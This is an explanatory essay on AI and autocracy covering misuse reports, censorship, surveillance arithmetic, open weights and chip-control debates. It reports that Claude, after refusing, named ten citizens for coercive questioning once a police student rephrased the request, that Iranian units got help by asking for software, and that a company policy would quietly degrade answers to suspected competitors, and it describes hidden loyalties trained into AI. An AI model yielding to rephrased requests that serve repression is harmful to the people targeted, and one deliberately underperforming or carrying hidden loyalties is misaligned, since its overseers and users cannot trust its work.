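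China may start withholding models too. In June and July 2026 its commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials also talked about making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law. A group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system that would let developers publish basic tools after a simple filing but require them to keep the most sensitive models private or inside China. According to Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026), Beijing was also considering controls on training data and chip designs. Chinese companies also withhold models on their own initiative. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety tests because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model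 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Xi Jinping, China's leader, told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing weights, but in the same speech Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets the speech as a sign that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

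The first concrete proposal came on 16 October, when two ministries opened a consultation on adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. They proposed banning exports of AI technology for writing malicious code and restricting exports of technology that finds software flaws. Sending a restricted model abroad for a customer to run would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it over the internet would not, so Chinese companies could keep selling access that they or Beijing could later cut off. The proposal exempts anything already public, and Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights seven weeks earlier.

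## What have autocrats and their opponents done with AI so far?

Much of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell access to closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse by their customers, ban the accounts they catch and publish some of the cases. The reports are unusually detailed because police officers and propagandists had to explain their work to the model before it could help them. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and they benefit from looking vigilant. They also can't see what anyone does with an open-weight model on their own computer. The cases are therefore good evidence of what some governments have tried, but not of how common it is.

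### Paperwork for the secret police

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described surveillance by people the company linked to the governments of China, Iran and Mali. These people used Claude mostly for office work and programming. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that none of them needed Anthropic's most powerful models.

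One person in China compiled files on Catholic cardinals in Asia, Presbyterian leaders in Taiwan, Tibetans in exile and members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Each file followed a template with a space for scandals and anything else officials could use as leverage. Anthropic concluded that a religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts was now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. But it published details of only one operator doing a team's work, so it isn't clear how many analysts left.

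A Chinese municipal police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. A police academy student asked Claude for advice on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after the student rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for coercive questioning, close monitoring or interception before they could file petitions. A local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for such work, and asked for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

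In Syria, a suspected contractor for Chinese state security tried to recruit people who could report on Uyghurs serving in the new Syrian army. The contractor knew no Arabic and used Claude to turn chatter from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles, draft messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies as they came in. The profiles noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese police could threaten.

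The largest system was in Mali, where soldiers seized power in 2020. One consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, which collects call records, texts and calls from all three mobile operators, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part of the system that writes a file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the programming help, but the intelligence service kept Lakana 360 because it runs on models installed in Mali.

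Two Iranian security units used 16 Claude accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, in a country of about 90 million. It analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. The other unit built a browser extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but harvested users' social media identities. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped when the units asked for software.

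Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. If so, its main effect so far is to reduce the number of loyal staff a ruler needs. But Claude only replaced people who read, translated and wrote reports. Rulers still need people to follow and arrest suspects, and those people can refuse. Anthropic could see the files but not what the police did with them, so it can't say whether they led to more arrests.

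### Chinese models for the police and the army

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to worry about account bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others, and trials of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models running locally. According to the reports, police used AI to monitor and profile people and to translate and write posts. OpenAI could not confirm these claims. The user had little reason to make them up when asking a chatbot for edits, but may have had some reason to exaggerate in reports for a superior.

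The same user asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. The campaign went ahead anyway, and about two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT for help with a progress report on it.

The evidence on military use comes mainly from documents. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese army tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle that it said could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour, and researchers in Xi'an said their system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Norinco and the researchers had an interest in promoting their work, and Reuters could not establish that all the products existed. The tenders do show that the Chinese army wanted to use a civilian model that anyone could download.

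### Censorship and slanted answers

Older censorship software searches for banned words, so people write around it with puns and allusions, but a language model can judge what a sentence means. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese database that contained 133,000 examples of text, along with instructions for a language model to flag sensitive material about politics, social life and the army. One example was a complaint about police extorting money from business owners. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it ran on a live platform.

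Anthropic found a smaller operation by a suspected contractor for the Chinese government. The operation used Claude to score 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity and rewrite them for officials, changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting "human rights violations" in scare quotes. This helped officials decide what to worry about and hid the original wording from them, but it did not block any articles.

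China also censors what its models tell the public. Since 2023 its rules have required generative AI services to reflect "core socialist values". In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek refused to answer about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. CAISI, an American agency, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI was comparing American products with their competitors, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

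Users who download a model can remove some of this. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Most people use the version in the app, though.

Models built outside China also repeat propaganda. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which supports dissidents, reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 14 themes of Russian propaganda, such as the claim that Russia was rescuing Ukrainian children. The most advanced model from Mistral, a French company, came 47th and scored below 40%. HRF warns that models can absorb propaganda when governments flood the internet with it. That could explain Mistral's low ranking, but so could weaker training in spotting false claims. None of these tests measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

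### Influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian campaign and one Iranian one. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It employed local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published appeared to be their own work, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in some of these they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

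One of their claims held up in part. They said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish news report about it led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's admirers from entry. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found, because a politician had responded in public. That is a small effect for the most successful case, and most of the trick needed only a convincing letter.

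The Iranian campaign depended more on AI. Its operators invented seven writers, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, and placed almost 100 of them in small outlets around the world. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such convincing English a few years earlier. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a company for hire, but could not identify which one.

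Campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts usually reached almost nobody, however much text they produced. The Chinese police user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. By late November 2025, none of the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel attacking Takaichi had more than four views. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had filled about 70 fake news sites with 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, which also drew little response.

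Operations had a wider reach where the operators already had an outlet. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write items for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017. Anthropic rated this operation four on the Breakout Scale, which measures reach from one to six, and rated the French agency's sites two.

Audience figures are a poor measure of harassment, since the target may be one person. The Chinese police reports describe fake obituaries for a dissident, Jie Lijian, and thousands of complaints meant to make X restrict another critic's account. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted that account, and found impostors using its name and photograph. It couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. The user claimed that some dissidents had stopped posting, but three of the accounts the police had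 targeted were still active at the end of November 2025.

AI has clearly made such campaigns cheaper to run, but DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains uncertain whether they move public opinion at all. The companies can count posts and views, but nobody has compared the opinions of people who saw the posts with those of similar people who didn't, the comparison Adena and colleagues made for radio.

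### Can an algorithm find the next dissident?

Every system described so far started with people or topics the police already cared about. A more ambitious system would scan a whole population to predict who will cause trouble. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that this cannot work well, however good the technology gets.

Such a system gives each person a risk score, and the police have to choose a cut-off. Suppose a strict cut-off flags 1,000 innocent people and finds six of ten real organisers, leaving four free, while a looser one finds all ten but flags 50,000 innocent people, wasting police time and angering those wrongly flagged. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and think it makes governments swing between tightening and loosening control.

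The rarity of real threats makes the choice harder. In one example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It probably catches all ten threats, but it also flags about 10,000 other people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But the result depends heavily on the accuracy.

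| Accuracy | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

At 99.99% accuracy, the police get a list of about 110 names. A court in a democracy could not jail 110 people to stop ten, but a government that doesn't care about the other 100 could detain all 110 in a weekend. The authorities in Xinjiang accepted far worse odds when they sent most of one week's flagged list to the camps. False alarms limit a ruler only if they use up his officers' time or provoke a reaction he fears.

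He may not need a 99.99% system either. Suppose a language model reads the messages of the 10,010 people whom the 99% system flagged, and is also 99% accurate. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, it clears all but 100 of the innocent people and still flags nearly all the threats. An analyst who spent an hour on each file would need about five years. Claude was already doing this kind of work for the Chinese religious affairs office.

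But the two systems would probably share some mistakes. Both may flag someone who often phones relatives abroad, for example. If the second system repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 5,000 innocent people would stay on the list.

The better reasons to doubt such predictions concern the data, not the arithmetic. With only ten threats in a million people, developers have few examples to train the system on. Some of the events that turn a person into an organiser, such as a cousin's arrest, may happen only after the system makes its prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people learn what the system looks for and change their slang or leave their phones at home. Local officials also falsify the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

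But evasion has drawbacks. An organiser who leaves a phone at home is harder to track but also harder to reach. In Mali, Lakana 360 flags people who use encryption or a VPN, so hiding messages can attract attention.

### Known and unknown people

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps autocrats find people they already know about. If the police search a million faces for a match to one activist's photograph, a system that is 99.99% accurate would return about 100 wrong faces, but an officer can compare each with the photograph in a few seconds. When the police are looking for someone who might organise a protest next year, they have no photograph to compare, and checking each name means investigating that person's life.

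Their main example of a failed system is China's health code, which mixed both tasks. During the Covid pandemic, an app gave each user a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop them from travelling or leaving home. Some people had to quarantine because of errors in phone-location data, which are the false alarms that the calibration argument predicts.

Visible abuse of the health-code system hurt the government more than any of the system's errors. In the most notorious case, in June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, deliberately turned the codes of 1,317 people red because rural banks had frozen their deposits and they might come to the city to protest. The officials had a list of depositors, so they did not need a prediction. The abuse became a national scandal, the city punished five officials, and depositors protested in Zhengzhou the following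 month anyway.

It is also unclear whether the health code brought people out in November 2022, when protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. They were angry about lockdowns, which confined whole districts regardless of individual risk, so even a perfectly accurate code would not have helped them much. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a clear case of swinging from too much control to too little, but the economy was struggling and the virus was already spreading fast. The police meanwhile detained some of the protesters, so they were still pursuing known people while the system for sorting everyone else collapsed.

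Protests broke out in Iran in 2022 after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of police who enforced the dress code. The government then installed AI cameras to detect women who had not covered their hair. Police sent warnings to car owners and impounded some vehicles. In 2025, United Nations investigators described an app, Nazer, through which approved users could report women in vehicles for not covering their hair.

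Many women continued to appear in public with their hair uncovered. Anastasopoulos and Lian present this as a failure of AI control, but the difficulty of detecting rare events does not explain it. Suppose 100,000 women pass a set of cameras and 20,000 of them are uncovered. A 99% accurate system would correctly flag 19,800 of them and mistakenly flag 800 covered women, so 96% of its alerts would be right. The police would then have to punish some 20,000 women, many of whom would be back on the street the next day. The cameras could not solve that problem, and they did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, which the government ended by shooting protesters. Nobody seems to have measured how many women covered their hair because of the cameras, so we know only that defiance continued.

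Cameras can also frighten people who are not being watched. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know when a guard is looking. They predict that the fear will fade once people see the system make mistakes, and advise democracies to publicise its failures. This may work where the system really does perform poorly, but it would be dangerous advice for an activist whose photograph is already on file.

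### What opponents have done

In December 2023 Pakistan's opposition party PTI held an online rally at which its imprisoned founder, Imran Khan, appeared to speak. Khan had passed notes to his lawyers, and the party used AI to turn them into a four-minute speech in his voice. The rally drew several million views despite internet disruptions. PTI-backed candidates did well in the election two months later, but nobody knows how many votes the speech brought them.

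Journalists have used AI to hide their identities. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, Nicolás Maduro's government arrested reporters and protesters. A group of Venezuelan news outlets responded with a video bulletin presented by two AI-generated newsreaders, La Chama and El Pana, so that no reporter had to appear on screen. This protected reporters better than a mask would, though the police could still look for the people who wrote the bulletin.

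HRF runs three-day "Agent Camps", where dissidents learn to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as building a website or handling paperwork. HRF and a company called Finite have also begun running open-weight models locally and connecting them to the agents, so dissidents don't have to rely on a hosting company. HRF recommends caution even with good open models such as GLM-5.2, because its developer, Z.ai, has ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the online version sends data to China. The downloaded version doesn't send data to China but may still give slanted answers, which matters much more for writing about Tiananmen Square than for drafting a grant application. Running a model locally also doesn't protect the computer from seizure or spyware.

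Opponents also run influence campaigns. Anthropic linked one to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to chat with his contacts in his style, apparently without their knowledge. The operators also profiled people inside Iran by city, age, politics and arrest history. Such a database would be very useful to Iran's police if they obtained it.

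In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 fake stories supporting the Awami League, the party that had ruled until a popular uprising in 2024. The operator wanted the stories to be simple enough for "even village people" to understand. The Awami League is now in opposition, but its government had become increasingly authoritarian, so the campaign is a poor example of AI being used against autocracy. Anthropic found no evidence that either campaign reached a wide audience.

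Some opponents attack the government's AI instead. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists painted their faces to confuse facial recognition. The Moscow metro's cameras helped police find Nikolay Glukhin after he protested alone in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, want researchers to build better defences, such as phone software that scrambles faces in real time, but warn that these could stop working whenever the government updates its models.

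There is much less evidence that any of this has had an effect than there is for the spread of phones in Africa or VK in Russia. For the Khan and Venezuelan cases, there are audience figures at best, and HRF's accounts of its training come from people who run or support it. Nobody has compared dissident groups that use AI with similar groups that don't. Such a study would be hard because groups that hide their work from the police also hide it from researchers.

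## Which of the historical lessons carry over to frontier AI?

In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, recalls thinking of Orwell's rule when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because the new language models looked like tanks. The comparison was reasonable, since only a few companies could train such a model and the best ones ran on their owners' computers. Training is still very expensive, but anyone can now copy a strong open model onto a hard drive, much as rebels could smuggle a rifle.

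Orwell's rule therefore gives different answers for different uses of AI. A government that wants to outfight another great power needs the best models and a vast number of chips, so for that purpose AI still resembles the tank. A free model from last winter is enough for a secret police force to sort citizens' messages, or for a journalist to translate a leaked document.

### Three kinds of spread

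At least three kinds of AI "proliferation" are under way, though people often argue about them as if they were one. AI is spreading to rival states, which affects wars and the balance of power. It is spreading to autocratic governments, which affects the people they rule, whether or not those governments threaten anyone abroad. And it is spreading to citizens, who include dissidents and journalists but also criminals and terrorists.

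China is both a rival of the United States and an autocracy, and Americans arguing about China often shift from one concern to the other. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the chip controls. She thought this was partly because hurting China was one of the few aims that people in Washington shared.

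| Measure | Rival states | Autocratic governments | Citizens under them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's weights | Get the model at once | Get it at once, if they have some chips | Get it, but few can run a large one |
| Restrict chip sales | Fall behind, or build their own chips | Lose scale, but can still run older models | Lose access too |
| Sell access online and ban misusers | Can distil the answers | Get help until the company notices | Get help, unless either government blocks it |
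| Fix security flaws in ordinary phones | Lose some ways to spy | Lose some ways to spy | Gain protection if they update |

Only the last measure clearly favours citizens over the government that rules them. Most proposals for AI policy concern the first three.

### Does open release check concentrated power?

The usual case for publishing weights is that it reduces dependence on a few companies. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that followed the launch of Kimi K3, makes this case without mentioning autocrats. It argues that closed models leave a critical technology with a few providers, whose failures would then affect everyone. It concedes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that outsiders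 can find weaknesses more easily in a model they can examine.

Some signatories also stand to make money. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that Nvidia benefits when many developers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi still thinks a variety of models could reduce the concentration of power. Chatham House, a British think tank, holds that only wider access can reduce it.

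In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to companies deciding who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen Claude's answers to people who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the decision should never have been the company's to make. He proposes a research commons with public and charitable money and enough compute for independent scientists to work near the frontier, though he does not want openness at all costs.

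His precedent is the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open when telephone and computer companies wanted a closed system. Because every network uses the same open protocols, a website needs no telephone company's permission, which makes the internet a good precedent for competition between companies. But the shared protocols also let Geedge sell similar filters to Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia, so the internet is a poor precedent for checking autocrats.

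The history of printing gives more support to advocates of openness. A German lord could pressure a town's only printer more easily than five. If one company refuses to host a model for a dissident group, the group can try another. This helps only if some of the hosts are outside the ruler's reach. Few firms inside an autocracy have the chips to run a large model, and the government can license them as Louis XIV licensed the printers of Paris.

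*Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025) makes the more direct argument for freedom, that outsiders can retrain an open model to remove censorship but cannot do this with a closed one. Retraining can get a model to discuss a subject that it learned about and was then trained to avoid. But if the developer removed the Tiananmen massacre from the original training text, there is less to recover.

Open release of AI models is a plausible check on AI companies and on any government that relies on a few of them. Its effect on a government that already controls its country's internet, data and courts is much less certain, because that government can download the models too.

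### Are chips like uranium?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that comparing AI with the printing press understates the danger, and they compare it instead with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their plan treats compute like enriched uranium, as a scarce physical input that governments can count and track. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

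Their non-proliferation policy targets terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences and would report every resale. A chip could estimate its location from signal delays and stop working unless a trusted authority regularly renewed its permission. Against great powers, they rely mainly on deterrence. A country that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work, would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

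AI chips that needed monthly approval to run would be more like radio transmitters than uranium, because whoever gave the approval could shut them off. Hendrycks and his co-authors would like China to guard its AI chips too, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. This makes sense as a defense against terrorism. It would also help Beijing decide who in China could run a large model, though Beijing already has much of that power.

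In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that terrorists might use AI to build a bioweapon or attack a power grid, but thinks that trying to deny them the ability indefinitely would fail. Although the newest models cost more and more to train, any given level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. If matching some hacking skill costs $100 million at first and the cost falls by three-quarters every year, it will cost about $100,000 after five years. Controls that began with a few data centres would have to extend to gaming computers. Toner compares this to a world where bomb-makers need less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of it.

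Toner therefore treats the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", time for society to prepare for what attackers will soon have. Companies can repair software, and governments can stockpile masks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Modest delays in releasing new abilities are worthwhile because they lengthen this period. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

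She also distinguishes controls on a fixed ability from controls on the frontier. Export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can assemble hundreds of thousands of them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a frontier argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants democracies to deny them to China during the next several years, which he thinks will be decisive.

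Toner and Amodei therefore disagree less than it seems, and much depends on whether repression requires frontier models. Present evidence suggests that most of it does not. The Chinese, Iranian and Malian operators whom Anthropic caught did not need its strongest models.

If ten million people each send 50 texts a day, averaging 20 tokens each, a model would have to process ten billion tokens a day to read them all. At what the British testers paid to run GLM-5.2, about $46 per 100 million tokens, that would cost about $4,600 a day, or $1.7 million a year. The real cost might be several times higher, because the testers' price includes discounts for rereading much of the same material. Most governments could still afford it, and a chip embargo strict enough to prevent it would have to cover ordinary commercial servers. End-to-end encryption would be a bigger obstacle, since it would leave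 the model with little to read.

### Who does the adapting?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also reject non-proliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that restricting AI to a few companies makes society brittle, because many services then depend on the same model and one leak can undo the whole policy. They favour resilience, which means making harm less likely and less severe when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and support for the free press. They also recommend open releases, but more cautiously, because these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared.

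Their second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), warns about the damage strict controls do to democracies. It defines government action as "extraordinary" when it responds to predicted harm, restricts people who haven't caused any, and bypasses the usual lawmaking. The US government's June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's best models seems to have had all three features.

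Resilience works well against criminals, whom the government wants to stop, but much less well when the government is the threat. An autocrat will not fund early warning of his own abuses, and he has usually weakened the press and the courts already. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about the United States, so this limits where their argument applies but doesn't refute it. Their argument applies best to countries like Poland or Mauritius, where governments misused surveillance but voters could still remove them.

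### Is a copied model like a copied cipher?

Narayanan and Kapoor use the failure of American encryption controls in the 1990s as a precedent. It is sound on one point: once people abroad have the code, controls mostly hurt those who obey them.

A copied encryption program protects messages as well as the original. If a student in Minsk downloads the encryption program a bank uses, the police can't read her messages merely by buying a better one. A copied AI model, however, often has to compete with another model, so it matters who has the stronger model and more chips to run it on.

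Whether AI models that find software flaws help a government break into phones can depend on who has the better model first. Suppose a messaging app has 20 serious flaws, and its developers use an open model to find and fix 16. A government then uses a newer model that could have found 18 of the original 20. Since it misses only two, it finds at least two of the four that remain, and one may be enough to get into a phone. If the developers had the newer model first, they would fix 18. An attacker with the older model might then find nothing, if the last two flaws were also the hardest to find.

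This is the strongest argument for early access programmes like the one Anthropic ran for Mythos Preview, although Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts insufficient without help for schools, hospitals and power grids. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people are a better precedent than encryption. They have been free for years. After a bad period when teenagers could knock major websites offline, they became mainly defensive tools, because developers know their own software and can test it before release.

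For other tasks, a model's usefulness doesn't depend on whether an opponent has a better one. An open model that translates Farsi well will still do so after the interior ministry buys a better model. The encryption analogy holds for these tasks, including when a ministry uses a model to sort intercepted messages.

The analogy is also less reassuring now, since the discoveries of late 2026 suggest that stronger AI can weaken a cipher that protected everyone equally. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that AI also differs because people who download a model can use it but lack the compute to improve it as a frontier laboratory could. He nonetheless thinks open weights could decide whether people enter the AI age as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs", and would rather wait for a first serious incident than campaign for a ban now.

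### Equal access to models, unequal access to data

Rulers gained most from networks that collected searchable records, and AI makes this advantage larger because language models can read far more files than human staff can. The Stasi, for example, had files on millions of people but too few officers to read them all.

Suppose a newspaper in Bamako and Mali's intelligence service download the same open model. The intelligence service can connect it to the call records of 25 million SIM cards, while the newspaper has only its own archive and whatever people send in. Equal access to the model widens the gap between them, because the model is more useful to whoever has more data.

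Citizens do have some data that rulers would rather they didn't read. Local governments in Xinjiang had to publish the construction tenders that helped Shawn Zhang find the camps, and the Geedge leak was far too large for anyone to read by hand. A small group with an open model could search material like this much faster than Zhang could. This may turn out to be the best use of AI for opponents of autocrats, but it depends on officials continuing to publish tenders, which a ruler can stop quite easily, and on insiders or hackers leaking files.

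### Should democracies hold the lead?

Amodei thinks defences against AI-driven repression will work only if someone opposing it has comparable AI. Drones can stop drones, and good cyberdefence can stop cyberattacks, but not if the attacker's systems are much smarter and more numerous. He also fears that whoever is ahead in AI could use each generation to build the next and make that lead permanent. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, withhold them from adversaries and admit any country that accepted its standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression.

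Amodei has a commercial interest in this, since export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He has also criticised open release for years, and told Congress in 2023 that it was on a "very dangerous path", according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. But he counts AI companies among the possible threats to freedom, and wants a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's.

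The lead would mostly protect democracies from autocracies. It would do less for people who already live under an autocrat, as Amodei says. He considers a world where several blocs each have powerful AI and none can defeat the others. Each government could still repress its own people, who would have no such AI to defend themselves.

Another danger is that an autocrat could inherit powerful AI, as Hitler gained the Weimar government's radio transmitters by becoming chancellor. A democracy that builds overwhelming AI for its own defence is also building it for whoever wins a later election. Amodei proposes legal limits that would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk, and give anyone facing legal or regulatory action a right to AI as capable as the government's.

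That last idea deserves more attention than it has had, because it directly addresses the balance between a state and its citizens. But it needs courts that can enforce it. Weimar Germany had constitutional rights too, and Hitler's government suspended the most important ones by emergency decree four weeks after he took office.

### If soldiers and clerks are no longer needed

Many of the rulers who fell did so because people refused orders. Battalions in Monastir would not march in 1908, and the East German police let the Leipzig marchers pass in 1989. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit on autocrats, who have always needed humans to carry out their orders, because humans are often unwilling to go beyond a certain point. If he is right, this would be the biggest break with the historical cases, none of which involved a technology that could do the whole job of soldiers and police.

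*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, makes the fullest version of the argument. It describes three dangers: leaders could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could train hidden loyalties into a system that others then deploy, and a few people at a company or in a government could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. The paper covers coups in democracies as well as existing dictatorships, and recommends training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties and sharing access among several institutions.

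A ruler could gain a lot from machines that replace only some of his soldiers. Suppose a crackdown needs ten army units, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. All ten will obey only about 35% of the time. If machines do enough of the work that three units are sufficient, the figure rises to 73%. In practice, soldiers watch each other, so one refusal can set off more. That makes a small force even more attractive to a ruler, who can pick three units from his home region and pay them well.

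So far rulers have used AI for clerical work, such as reading intercepted calls in Mali and writing files on Asian cardinals in China, but people still make the arrests. Rulers' dependence on people who might refuse orders is also easy to overrate as a check on their power. Iran's security forces fired on crowds in January 2026 without large-scale defections.

Automation would also give new people the power to refuse, because somebody has to maintain the drones, update the software and hold the passwords. Uganda's officers reportedly couldn't use their spyware until Huawei's engineers helped, and in 1908 the sultan's own telegraph clerks pressed him for a constitution. A ruler who replaces 100,000 police officers with machines and 500 engineers has fewer people to watch, but each can do far more damage, and he may not understand their work well enough to know when they are disloyal.

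Davidson and his co-authors hope that well-trained AI would refuse to help autocrats, and Amodei wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. The record of refusals so far is poor. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, Claude complied with a rephrased request for advice on suppressing unrest, and anyone can retrain an open model to comply. When a soldier refuses, the ruler has one fewer person to carry out a crackdown, but a model's refusal does little to hinder the ruler if another model will do the job.

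### Could an autocrat's own AI capture him?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators should fear AI more than democrats do, because terror works on people, who can suffer, but not on software. A regime that promises free speech in its constitution but jails people for using it also depends on everyone understanding what not to say. People learn this quickly, but a chatbot trained on the constitution may repeat its promise of free speech.

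The evidence since then mostly goes against this. DeepSeek's models refuse to answer many of the questions that Beijing dislikes, and some pressure reaches models that autocrats don't control. A Meta Oversight Board study asked ten commercial models for pamphlets criticising world leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse if the leader or government restricted speech, according to Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. Claude, for example, refused to write one about China's leader or the king of Thailand.

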